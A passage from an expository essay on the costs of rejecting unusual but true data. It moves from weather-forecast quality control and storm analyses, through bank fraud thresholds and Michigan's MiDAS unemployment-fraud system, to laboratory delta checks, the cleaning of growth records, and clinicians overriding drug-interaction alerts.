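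The improvement for Lothar was smaller. The lowest observed pressure was 962.4 hPa, and the lowest in ERA-Interim was 978.0 hPa, a difference of 15.6 hPa. ERA-Interim had again rejected the lowest readings. Including them lowered the analysis to 976.9 hPa, a change of only 1.1 hPa, and a finer grid lowered it by another 2.6 hPa. ERA-Interim already had Lothar in the right place, but the storm was too small for its grid, so no weighting of the observations could have reproduced it properly.

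The readings that a check rejected, then, can't be blamed for everything wrong with a bad analysis. The rejections did a lot of harm in Martin's case, where the model could represent the storm but had put it in the wrong place. In Lothar's case, they explain about 7% of the error in the lowest pressure. The only way I know to separate the effect of the rejections from other causes of error is to rerun the case with the rejected readings restored, and few of the other fields that use plausibility checks can do that.

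### A wrong station in Antarctica

While testing the new rules, Tavolato and Isaksen found an Antarctic station whose pressure readings were always about 18 hPa from the forecast, probably because someone had recorded its altitude wrongly. The old limits would have rejected its readings. Even the relaxed limits rejected nearly all of them in the first week of the test. Then on 26 December 1999, the day Lothar struck Europe, the difference from the forecast happened to shrink slightly, and the relaxed limits accepted some of the readings.

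Each reading had a small weight. But the station reported every hour, and the software treated its reports as independent, so it counted a dozen copies of one error as a dozen separate pieces of evidence. There was little other data in the area to offset them. The analysis moved slightly towards the station's value, and the next forecast started from there. The station's next readings then differed less from the forecast, so more of them passed the check and their weights increased. After five analyses, each covering 12 hours, the forecast had moved about 8 hPa towards the wrong value.

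ECMWF had another program for correcting stations with a constant error, but it only handled errors of up to 15 hPa, and this station's had been 18 hPa. Once the forecast had moved far enough, the program removed the remaining 9 hPa. The station and the forecast then agreed, and the analysis stayed 9 hPa too low.

From then on, the departures would not have revealed a problem. Tavolato and Isaksen noticed it only because they could compare the analysis with a second one made without the relaxed limits. They fixed the problem by extending the correction program's range to 25 hPa, which allowed it to remove about 17 hPa of the station's error before the readings could harm the analysis.

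ECMWF had met almost the same problem in 1998, when it first used hourly pressure reports. It dealt with it then by treating successive errors from the same station as related. It later replaced this method with the correction program, whose 15 hPa range was safe as long as the rejection limits were much tighter than that. Relaxing the limits removed this protection, and ECMWF mistakenly did not adjust the program to match. Anyone who loosens a plausibility check should first find out what other errors it has been catching.

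### Asking the neighbours

Readings from a barometer in Martin's path and the one in Antarctica could both be 15 standard deviations from the forecast. But the French barometer had dozens of neighbours that also showed very low pressure, while the Antarctic one had almost none. Dee and colleagues at NASA based a check on this difference.

1. Mark every reading more than 2 standard deviations from the forecast as suspect, but don't reject any yet.
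2. Predict each suspect reading from the readings nearby that are not suspect.
3. Measure how much those neighbours differ from the forecast, compared with what is normal. If they vary twice as much as usual, double the tolerance.
4. Accept a suspect reading if it is within 3 standard deviations of the prediction, after this adjustment. It then counts as a neighbour for the others.
5. Repeat until no more readings pass, and reject the rest.

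The third step adapts the check's tolerance to the weather, so it is wider in storms than in calm conditions. Only readings that aren't suspect can widen it, which prevents a group of wild errors from getting one another accepted. In January 2000 the first step marked 9.4% of pressure readings from surface stations as suspect, and the full procedure rejected 1.2%.

Dee and colleagues tried the check on the storm Martin, with and without the adaptive step. With fixed tolerances, the system rejected a whole cluster of readings near the centre at midday on 27 December. The three lowest averaged 974.2 hPa, about 17 hPa below the lowest pressure in the analysis. With adaptive tolerances, it accepted almost all of them, and by 6 p.m. the analysed storm was 5.2 hPa deeper, at 973.6 hPa.

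The only reading the adaptive check rejected at midday was a ship's report of 879.8 hPa, which was clearly wrong and could have come from a single wrong digit in 979.8. At other times it also rejected some reports that were probably true. A station on the French coast reported 971.3 hPa at 5 p.m., 976.8 at 6 and 982.8 at 7, as would be expected if a storm had passed quickly overhead. The check rejected the first reading because it treated all readings in a six-hour period as simultaneous, so the station's later reports seemed to contradict it.

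Early that morning, the check had also rejected seven ship reports of a sudden fall in pressure, which were among the first signs of the storm. Nearby buoys had recorded a change in wind direction consistent with the fall, but the check compared pressures only with other pressures. Dee and colleagues think the model might have detected the storm earlier with these reports.

The check would probably have rejected the Antarctic station's reports because nothing nearby supported them, but it rejected the seven ships' reports for the same reason. When only a few isolated instruments observe an extreme event, all their reports may start out as suspect, and the check then rejects them all. Huber weights would give such reports some influence, at the risk of giving the Antarctic station's reports some too. Neither method can distinguish a lone true report from a lone false one without other evidence,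 such as the wind at the buoys or the fact that the Antarctic station had been wrong by the same amount every hour for a week.

Forecasting centres often combine several checks. Schraff (2013), at the German weather service, tested an additional check on the storm Lothar because such a check can reject correct observations. The check rejected four readings during the morning, but a later comparison with surrounding data restored them.

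### When a true reading does damage

Even an accurate reading can harm an analysis. In October 2015, aircraft dropped instruments called dropsondes into Hurricane Joaquin to measure the wind as they fell. ECMWF had set especially loose limits for dropsondes, at 10 times the expected error, because they are accurate and go where few other instruments can. *On the initialization of Tropical Cyclones* (Bonavita, Dahoui and colleagues, 2017) reports that some of the measured winds differed from the forecast by up to 70 metres per second.

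A difference this large can occur even when the instrument works and the forecast is only slightly wrong. Winds on opposite sides of a hurricane's eye blow in opposite directions, so if the forecast puts the eye slightly to one side of its true position, a dropsonde may measure a wind of 35 metres per second from the north where the forecast has 35 from the south.

ECMWF's method finds the best analysis through a series of small corrections and assumes that the atmosphere responds roughly in proportion to each one. The dropsonde winds required corrections too large for that assumption to hold, and some analyses failed to produce an answer. When Bonavita and colleagues removed those winds, the failures stopped, but the hurricane in the analysis was then consistently too weak.

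The Huber weights didn't prevent this, partly because ECMWF did not apply them in the first round of corrections, which is usually the largest. ECMWF had also begun to estimate the forecast's uncertainty separately for each place and day. This is sensible, but the estimated uncertainty was high near a hurricane, so the software both accepted observations further from the forecast and made larger corrections in response to them. In July 2017 ECMWF introduced an adaptive check for dropsondes.

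In Joaquin's case, the readings were true, but the software couldn't absorb them all at once. A plausibility check is a poor tool for this problem because it records a good instrument as a suspicious one. I think it would be better to have a separate label for readings that the model can't use, as with the stations in Alpine valleys.

### Current practice

ECMWF still uses Huber weights for conventional instruments. In the version of its system that went into operation on 12 May 2026, the software uses a land station's pressure reading without flagging it if the reading is less than 3 standard deviations from the forecast. It flags but still uses readings between 3 and 18 standard deviations away, and rejects those at 18 or more. According to ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), the weights now apply in every round of corrections, including the first.

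According to the observations volume of ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), the software used to compare readings only with the original forecast. It now repeats the comparison as the analysis improves, so a reading that first looked absurd can be reconsidered if other data have corrected a storm's position in the analysis. ECMWF also uses monthly monitoring to maintain a blocklist of stations whose readings are too noisy or, on average, too far from its forecasts.

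The system's labels can mislead anyone who tries to count its mistakes. If a reading's final weight is below 0.25, the software records it as both "active" and "rejected", even though it has used the reading. A search of the archive for rejected data therefore returns these readings along with those that had no influence at all.

The six-standard-deviation filter on training data for the AI model Vernier is close to the limit that ECMWF gave up in 2009. The two limits aren't directly comparable, because a forecasting centre can recheck a reading against its neighbours within hours, whereas Vernier's designers were cleaning a large archive. But training can use weights too, so a doubtful reading could be given less weight instead of being kept in full or thrown away.

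People still investigate a few important readings by hand. In October 2025 a dropsonde in Hurricane Melissa reported a gust of 252 miles per hour just before it hit the sea near Jamaica. *Record-breaking winds confirmed for Hurricane Melissa* (Merket, 2025) reports that the US National Hurricane Center called the gust a potential record and asked the research centre that had developed the dropsonde to examine the data. The researchers looked for gaps in the measurements and checked whether the numbers were consistent with the laws of physics and the usual behaviour of hurricanes. They found nothing wrong and confirmed the gust, which beat the previous dropsonde record of 248 miles per hour from 2010. Researchers had similarly reviewed an even stronger reading from Hurricane Katrina, but discarded it because they found serious problems in the data.

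## When is it worth refusing an honest but unusual transaction?

A bank has to let a doubtful payment through, refuse it, or hold it while someone checks. It can't approve part of a purchase the way a forecasting system can give a doubtful reading a third of its normal weight. Whichever it chooses, a mistake may harm a customer who had no part in the decision.

### How a payment gets its score

Early fraud systems used simple rules, such as flagging any payment above a certain amount or from another country. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, describe a more typical modern system, which they built with data from the Spanish bank BBVA. The data covered 900 million card transactions over about three years. About one in 7,400 was fraudulent. Their system works as follows:

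1. It records the details of a payment, such as the amount, the currency, the type of shop and whether the customer was present.
2. It summarises the card's history: the average payment and how much payments vary, the usual time between them, and how many different shops and countries the customer has used. It can also work out the average hour at which the customer shops.
3. It runs all this through 100 decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions learned from past payments already labelled as honest or fraudulent. Together the trees produce a score.
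4. It flags the payment if the score is above a threshold.

The design uses the card's history to estimate how likely this customer would be to make the payment, and the labelled frauds to estimate how likely a thief would be to make it. Together these give a likelihood ratio, so the design is better than a rule that measures only distance from the average.

A fraud check based on past spending can mistake honest people who change their habits for thieves. A thief tends to make large purchases in quick succession at shops the cardholder has never used, but so does someone who has just moved abroad and is furnishing a flat. *A data mining approach using transaction patterns for card fraud detection* (2013) mentions changes in income, lifestyle and home as common reasons why spending patterns shift, and finds that relatively large honest payments set off false alarms. More history won't help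 much, because it describes how the customer spent before the change.

### The cost-based threshold

Suppose the probability that a payment is fraudulent is p. A fraud that gets through costs L, and refusing an honest customer costs C. The expected costs are

- approve: p × L
- refuse: (1 − p) × C

Refusing is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a fraud costs the bank $200 (L) and refusing an honest payment costs it $20 (C), the threshold is a fraud probability of 20/220, or about 9%. Among payments at the threshold, the bank refuses ten honest customers for each fraud it stops, and those ten refusals cost as much as the fraud would have. Payments with higher scores are more likely to be fraudulent, so across all refusals the bank turns away fewer than ten honest customers per fraud.

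If one payment in 7,400 is fraudulent, a purchase has to be more than 700 times as typical of a thief as of the customer for the probability of fraud to reach 9%.

A bank that refuses a payment with a 9% chance of fraud doesn't believe the payment is fraudulent. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. A refusal is therefore very weak grounds for treating the customer as a suspect afterwards. Whether to refuse a payment is also a different question from what to believe, which is what Hume and Price argued about.

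The threshold depends on the size of the payment, as in an example from Elkan. When the bank approves a payment, it earns 2% if the payment is honest and loses the full amount if it is fraudulent. Refusing an honest payment annoys the customer and loses the bank $20. Refusing a fraud is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud or help catch the criminal.

| Payment | Threshold from the simple formula, C = $20 | Threshold from Elkan's costs |
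|---|---|---|
| $20 | 50% | 34% |
| $200 | 9% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 1% | 3% |

An honest customer who makes an unusually large purchase is at a double disadvantage. The size of the payment raises its fraud score and also lowers the score at which the bank should refuse it.

The amount of a payment can understate L. According to *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020), thieves often test a stolen card with one or two payments before attempting larger ones, and a system that counts only the amount may not flag the tests. A bank can also lose a customer over fraud. According to the University of Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business, marketing researcher Vamsi Kanuri found that people lose trust and close their accounts if the bank can't tell them who was responsible.

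C is harder to estimate, and designers often assume a value. *SecureBank* (2025) sets its threshold by treating a missed fraud as 50 times as costly as a false alarm. By the formula, this means refusing a transaction when the probability of fraud is above about 2%. The paper describes the ratio as an experimental assumption, not an estimate of real banking costs.

### Asking the customer

The customer usually knows whether the payment is genuine. Suppose the bank can message the customer for confirmation, that this costs $1 in staff time and inconvenience, and that the answer is always right. Asking is cheaper than approving if 200p is more than 1, which means p is above 0.5%, and cheaper than refusing if 20(1 − p) is more than 1, which means p is below 95%. The bank should therefore ask whenever p is between 0.5% and 95%, and the 9% threshold no longer matters.

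Asking customers to confirm transactions bothers more people. When the probability of fraud is 0.5%, the bank questions 199 honest customers for each fraud. But answering a message is much less trouble for a customer than having a card that doesn't work.

The range shrinks if the answers are less reliable, and it matters a great deal which kind of error occurs.

| What goes wrong | Asking is cheapest when p is between |
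|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5% and 95% |
| One in ten honest customers gives up | 1.5% and 94% |
| Half of fraudulent payments get confirmed | 1% and 16% |
| Nine in ten fraudulent payments get confirmed | 5% and 9.5% |

Honest customers who give up make little difference in this example. Losing one in ten is realistic for a clumsy check. A stakeholder told Frontier Economics for its *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) that the share of customers completing their payments fell by about 10 percentage points at one UK payment firm after it began asking them to use a card reader the first time they paid a shop directly from their bank account.

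False confirmations do much more damage, and they are common in authorised push payment (APP) scams, where a criminal persuades someone to send the money themselves. The bank asks whether the customer wants to make the payment, and the customer truthfully says yes. Victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what has happened, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association. The question works well against a stolen card, unless it goes to a phone the thief also has. A scam victim needs a different question, such as whether they have ever met the person they are paying.

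A bank can also delay a payment instead of refusing it. UK firms may hold a payment for up to four business days to investigate if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, as the Financial Conduct Authority explains in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). A delay gives a victim the chance to reconsider or talk to a relative, but for an honest business with wages due on Friday, a four-day delay may be as bad as a refusal.

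### How many honest payments do banks flag?

Wedge and colleagues compared BBVA's existing system with their own on about 1.85 million payments. They first set the threshold to catch about 89% of frauds, then adjusted it to give more weight to large payments.

| System | Honest payments flagged | Share of flags that were fraud | Frauds missed | Total cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 289,124 | 12% | 4,741 | €444,560 |
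| New system, first threshold | 53,592 | 41% | 5,247 | €678,283 |
| New system, adjusted for amount | 133,254 | 22% | 4,729 | €255,066 |

The existing system flagged about 16% of honest payments in the test. The new one cut this to 3% at the first threshold by using each card's history better. Better information can reduce both false alarms and missed fraud, whereas moving a threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

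The first threshold still cost the bank more than the old system did, because the frauds it missed were large. The adjustment fixed this by preventing about €567,000 more fraud, but it also flagged about 80,000 more honest payments. It therefore prevented roughly €7 of fraud per extra flag, and whether that was worthwhile depends on C. The bank's estimate for these extra flags works out at less than €2 each. If each one costs the customer, the shop and the bank more than €7 in total, the adjustment made things worse overall, even though it saved the bank over €400,000.

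These rates don't apply to all cards. The test used only cards that had been used fraudulently at some point, so about one payment in 43 was fraudulent. Across all of BBVA's cards, only one payment in 7,400 is fraudulent. If the new system flagged the same 3% of honest payments there, it would raise about 250 false alarms for every fraud it caught. Cards with no history of fraud may well produce fewer false alarms, but the test doesn't measure how many fewer.

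More recent figures are hard to find. Frontier Economics evaluated the UK's scam policies for the Payment Systems Regulator and published its results in July 2026, but payment firms gave it no comparable data on false-positive rates, how often they held payments, or how many legitimate payments they delayed. The widely repeated claim that one customer in six had a valid payment declined within a year comes from a consultancy's 2015 report. Banks often don't find out whether a payment they refused was honest, unless they let through a random sample of the payments they would otherwise refuse.

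### When someone else bears the cost

The formula's result depends on the costs entered into it, and the firm that sets the threshold naturally counts its own. Wedge and colleagues estimated the cost of a false alarm by assuming that half of the refused sales would not go through on the same card, and that the bank would lose a 1.75% fee on those. This comes to about €1.10 per false alarm for the existing system. They discuss the shop's lost sale and the customer's annoyance but leave both out of the calculation. Some of the studies in the 2020 survey include only the cost of contacting the cardholder.

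If L is still $200 but the firm counts C as $1.10 instead of $20, it should refuse a transaction when the probability of fraud reaches 0.55%. At the margin, it then turns away about 180 honest customers per fraud instead of ten. The firm's arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the other $18.90 of the loss, which someone else bears.

A single figure for C also hides large differences between customers. If refusing a payment would make a family lose the house they are buying, C might be thousands of dollars. Even if C is $500 and L is $200, the bank should refuse only if the probability of fraud is above 71%.

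The loss from fraud can also fall on someone else, which has the opposite effect, because a card issuer that can pass the loss on to the shop or the cardholder has less reason to stop the fraud. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) shows how the division of losses has changed for US debit cards. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, fraud in payments with the card present fell slightly between 2021 and 2023, to 14.2 cents per $100. Shops and card issuers lost less, but cardholders lost 0.8 cents more per $100. For online and other remote payments on the smaller networks, shops' losses more than doubled, from 5.4 to 12.8 cents per $100.

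Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of APP scams, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. In the formula, this raised L for the firms and left C unchanged, so they should have become more suspicious, and they did. One firm told Frontier Economics that it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before".

The rule seems to have reduced losses from scams. Frontier Economics estimates that they fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, with the largest falls at firms that previously had the highest scam rates. But the rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The estimate also leaves out scams that victims take a long time to notice, which UK Finance has complained about because romance and investment scams are often slow.

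Firms' extra costs, mostly for fraud prevention, were £44 million to £56 million a year, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. That benefit doesn't account for the harm to honest customers, which nobody could measure. If delaying an honest payment does £5 of harm on average, between 3.4 and 5.8 million extra delays a year would cancel the benefit. Frontier Economics considers its estimate conservative, since scams would probably have grown without the rule.

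The evidence about honest customers is mostly from interviews. Firms said they had concentrated on riskier payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges, and on customers likely to be scammed. One firm described these customers as elderly people who were not very "tech savvy" and had a lot of money in their accounts. They get more protection but also have to answer more questions about their own money. Some people were grateful that their bank had stepped in, and the ombudsman received relatively few complaints about delays. But a consumer group described a scam victim who had very limited mobility and depended on online banking, so a frozen account was a serious matter. The regulator plans to consult formally on the policies in December 2026 (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026).

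Customers can leave a bank that carelessly refuses their transactions, so the bank eventually bears some of the harm. People who depend on a government agency cannot switch to another one.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan began using a computer system called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. It also searched six years of old claims. By August 2015 it had made 62,784 fraud findings against 49,910 people, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017).

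MiDAS looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. One of its methods spread a worker's wages evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 across January and February, then lost the job and claimed benefits in March, would appear to have earned $500 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks on benefits. The method therefore made an ordinary history for an unemployed person look like fraud.

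The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, sometimes through an online account the person no longer used. If no answer came in time, it could find the person guilty of fraud by default. Asking is a good option when the answer is reliable, but silence from someone who never saw the question isn't evidence of fraud. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the state later admitted that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that the system had automatically added large fines and penalties.

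Several reviews found very high error rates:

- A state audit in February 2016 found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).
- The state acknowledged that 93% of the findings that no human had reviewed were wrong, InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports.
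- The agency then reviewed about 28,000 more cases. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of those it had examined that year, as it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so appeals alone would be a poor guide, but the state's own figure of 93% is almost the same. The overall share of false accusations is less clear. Michigan Building Trades puts it at 85%, which is hard to reconcile with the 47.5% and may cover only the fully automated decisions.

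The state seized wages, tax refunds and other assets from people it had accused, without due process, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General. Bridge Michigan describes a woman who declared bankruptcy, and an electrician whose wife cried before Christmas after the state demanded $13,000. Many people could not appeal in time because the agency had not properly told them about the accusation. A second audit, in 2016, criticised the agency for this.

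In August 2017 the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Accused claimants had also sued in 2015, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could receive money damages, and the state settled for $20 million that October. Michigan Public (2022) reported that some wrongly accused people were not eligible, partly because eligibility depended on when the state had first taken their money. A court gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the case began. There were about 3,000 plaintiffs, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

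The formula can be applied roughly to MiDAS. If 93% of its findings were wrong, it accused about 13 innocent people for each guilty one. The settlement averages about $6,700 per plaintiff before legal fees. If a false accusation costs that much, each correct finding would have to be worth nearly $90,000 to justify the false ones, far more than most fraudulent claims could bring in. The plaintiffs may have suffered more than the average accused person, but even at a tenth of that harm, each correct finding would have to be worth about $9,000.

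The agency, by contrast, paid nothing when it accused an innocent person, and it collected a penalty if the person paid up. Elkan shows that when a false alarm costs the decision-maker no more than leaving an honest person alone, the cheapest policy is to flag everyone. Nobody at the agency needs to have reasoned this way for the false accusations to continue, because they caused the agency no loss that would have prompted someone to look into them.

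Some later changes reduced the harm from a false accusation without making the system more accurate. In settling a separate federal lawsuit, the agency agreed to keep delaying collection while an appeal was pending, according to its own account in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). This gives an innocent person a chance to answer before losing any money.

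Withholding payment can also do harm if the investigation drags on. Fraud investigations multiplied during the Covid-19 pandemic, and a later state audit covered by Michigan Capitol Confidential found about 800,000 of them still open in December 2022. In nearly 80% of these, the agency had paid nothing on the claim. Many of these claims were probably fraudulent, but any honest claimants among them were left waiting without benefits, which for someone out of work is not very different from a refusal.

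## Why do clinicians override correct alerts?

Doctors override about four in five of the drug-interaction warnings their prescribing software shows them. Often the warning is true but doesn't change what they should do, because they already know the two drugs interact and are monitoring the patient. A small share of warnings should change the prescription, and doctors override some of those too.

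Software also screens some medical data before any doctor sees it. Laboratory programs hold back test results that look unlikely, and researchers' programs delete unlikely measurements from health records. Like a weather service's quality control, these filters can reject correct values because they are surprising. A doctor who dismisses alerts, by contrast, has usually learned to do so from experience.

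### Test results that change too much

A delta check compares a patient's test result with their previous one and flags it if the two differ too much. According to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*, Nosanchuk and Gottman proposed the method in 1974 to find misidentified specimens. For many tests, results vary less from day to day in one person than they do between people, so a sudden jump may mean the tube holds someone else's blood.

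Delta checks are often part of automatic verification, in which software releases ordinary results without human review and holds the rest for staff. Croatian guidelines from 2025, *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, advise laboratories not to let software release critical values, which are results that need urgent medical attention. A person should check these and immediately tell the clinician. Extreme results then get faster attention than ordinary ones, unlike the thermocouple readings that the computer at Three Mile Island printed as question marks.

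The limits for a delta check can guarantee regular false alarms. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, calculated limits for 19 blood measurements from pairs of consecutive results in patients with scheduled tests. They set the limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles, so about one in ten of these routine changes would fall outside them even if the laboratory made no mistakes. Changes in patients who are getting worse quickly or responding to treatment will presumably fall outside the limits more often.

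Schifman, Talbert and Souers (2017), in *Delta check practices and outcomes*, asked 49 laboratories to record how they responded to delta check flags and what they found. The laboratories reported on 4,505 occasions when a patient's results had triggered at least one flag, and found a problem with the specimen or the test on 234 of them (about 5%).

| Problem found | Occasions |
|---|---|
| Interference, such as from burst red blood cells | 77 |
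| Contamination, such as with fluid from a drip | 62 |
| Clotting | 51 |
| Wrong label | 12 |
| Fault in the analysis | 5 |
| Other | 27 |

The laboratories attributed about a third of the flagged changes to the patient's own physiology, and many others to treatment or blood transfusions. Delta checks also caught very few mislabelled specimens, which they were invented to catch. Talbert told Ford (2015), who covered the study for a pathologists' magazine, that this was the most notable finding.

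The true share of errors could be higher than 5%, because laboratories took no action on nearly a quarter of the occasions and could only find errors where they looked (verification bias). Ford reports that staff checked the current specimen 36 times as often as the previous one, although the previous specimen was at fault in 24% of the problems they found. NASA's ozone team similarly searched for a fault in the surprising satellite data and trusted the South Pole station. When laboratories took a fresh specimen, it triggered the delta check again 69% of the time, which suggests either that the change was real or that the earlier result was wrong.

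Laboratories seem to have withheld few true results. They withheld results on only 136 occasions, and most of those had an identified problem. The checks mainly delayed results and took up staff time, and laboratories could reduce both by choosing more carefully which tests to check. When staff investigated a flagged potassium result, they found a problem 14% of the time, compared with 2.5% for creatinine, a measure of kidney function. Red blood cells leak potassium when they burst, so a false rise in potassium is a common error. A delta check works best on a test like this, where errors tend to produce the kind of change it flags.

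### Real patients deleted from the records

Researchers who use heights and weights from health records usually remove implausible values first, because staff sometimes enter pounds as kilograms or type a weight into the box for height. A widely used program called growthcleanr compares each measurement with a weighted average of the same child's other measurements. *A framework for conducting GWAS using repeated measures data* describes its rules, which also remove duplicates and values copied forward from an earlier visit. In that study, the program removed between 4.2% and 16% of the measurements in each group of children.

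*An EHR-based framework for modeling growth curves and constructing growth centile charts* (2026) describes a project to draw growth charts for children with genetic disorders. The researchers cleaned the data with the same program, then applied a second check that excluded heights more than four standard deviations from a predicted growth curve. When they reviewed the exclusions by hand, they found that the cleaning had removed three patients because of their extreme heights. Two had Marfan syndrome, which makes people unusually tall, and one had Prader-Willi syndrome, which usually makes them short. The researchers put all three back. Without them, the charts would have left out some of the patients these disorders affected most.

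Other projects rely on fixed limits. *Obesity and BMI Cut Points for Associated Comorbidities* removed every height below 44 inches (112 cm), which would exclude some adults with dwarfism. *New growth charts for children and adolescents in Catalonia, Spain* (2026) followed a guideline from 1977 and excluded heights more than six standard deviations from the average for the child's age. Limits this wide will rarely exclude a true height, but when they do, the child is likely to have a rare disease.

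Nobody knows how many true values these rules delete. *Deriving Weight From Big Data* compared several methods of cleaning weight records but had no independent way to tell whether an outlier was an error or reflected a real change, such as major weight loss from illness or a leg amputation. The study concluded that a simple filter may be enough for large samples, which is probably right for calculating an average weight. It warned that results could differ in small groups of patients, where a few deleted values matter much more.

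### How often doctors override alerts, and why

Prescribing software warns a doctor about an order that might be dangerous, for example because the patient is allergic to the drug or takes another that interacts with it. The doctor overrides the alert by placing the order anyway. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, combined the available studies of interaction alerts and found that doctors overrode 79.8% of the alerts. The rate in individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%.

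Pharmacists or doctors judge whether an override was appropriate by reading the patient's record and comparing the decision with guidelines. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies of these judgments in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 63% to 100% for allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for interaction alerts. Reviewers within a study nearly always agreed with one another, so careless reviewing is unlikely to explain such a wide range. The hospitals had different alerts, and the studies probably used different standards. One team might accept "will monitor" as a good reason to override, while another might check whether anyone did the monitoring.

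Many alerts are of little use even when doctors read them carefully. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers examined 382 alerts and considered only 28, or 7.3%, clinically relevant. A doctor who ignored every alert would have been right 93% of the time, just as never forecasting a tornado would have been more accurate than Finley's forecasts. The researchers deliberately chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts is probably higher overall.

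Some alerts appear at the wrong time or to the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that prompts hospital doctors to verify a patient's home medications. It appears if the doctors open that part of the record before the pharmacists have finished with it.

Doctors also often know something that the software doesn't account for. One of the most common reasons they give for an override is that the patient has tolerated the drug before. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined alerts warning that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers, including ibuprofen. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such drugs before (845 of 1,412), but only 4% for patients who hadn't (37 of 949).

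If a patient has taken a drug safely before, that is evidence that they can take it again. It is better evidence against an immediate reaction than against harm that builds up slowly, such as a stomach ulcer. These doctors were weighing the alert against the patient's history rather than ignoring alerts indiscriminately, though this may have led some of them to the wrong answer.

### How much harm do overrides cause?

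Inappropriate overrides seem to be more dangerous than appropriate ones. CRICO, a medical malpractice insurer, summarises a 2018 study of intensive care units in which inappropriate overrides were six times as likely to be associated with potential or definite harm from a drug. But definite harm appears to be uncommon. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) describes an earlier study by the same group that found seven adverse drug events among more than 47,000 overridden alerts, though most of those overrides were appropriate.

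In primary care, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 drug interaction alerts overridden by the 62 clinicians who overrode them most. Reviewers judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin. The study counted these risks, which often lead to no harm.

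Comparing hospitals or doctors with and without alerts is more useful, because it includes any benefit from accepted alerts. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight suitable studies, covering 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts changed prescribing modestly but didn't significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The odds of these interactions were 14% lower with alerts, but the uncertainty ranged from 44% lower to 34% higher. Deaths were too rare to show a clear difference.

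*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) is more favourable. It covers all kinds of prescribing alert, and 58 of its 69 studies found an improvement in prescribing. Most of these were before-and-after comparisons, where other changes in the hospital can more easily distort the results. About 62% of the randomised trials found a benefit, compared with 89% of the other studies. Interaction alerts, which doctors often override, helped in five of the ten studies that tested them separately.

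So a high override rate doesn't show that patients are missing much benefit. If most interaction alerts wouldn't help patients, making doctors follow them wouldn't either. But even if the average benefit is small, a few alerts could have saved someone's life, and the existing trials are too small to detect them.

### Is it really fatigue?

People usually blame alert fatigue, meaning that doctors see so many alerts that they stop paying attention to them. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a way to measure it. A high override rate isn't enough to show fatigue, because it could also mean that the alerts are bad or that doctors have misjudged a particular kind. Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across kinds of alerts. Doctors who are too tired to read alerts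 should override all kinds at similar rates, whereas doctors who are making judgments should override some kinds more than others.

If fatigue were the main cause, removing poor alerts should also make doctors take the remaining ones more seriously. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) compared the five months before and after the change. An alert counts as accepted if the clinician cancelled the order. The last three rows include only orders that triggered a single alert.

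| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with at least one alert | 25.6% | 16.0% |
| Interaction alerts accepted | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Allergy alerts accepted | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |
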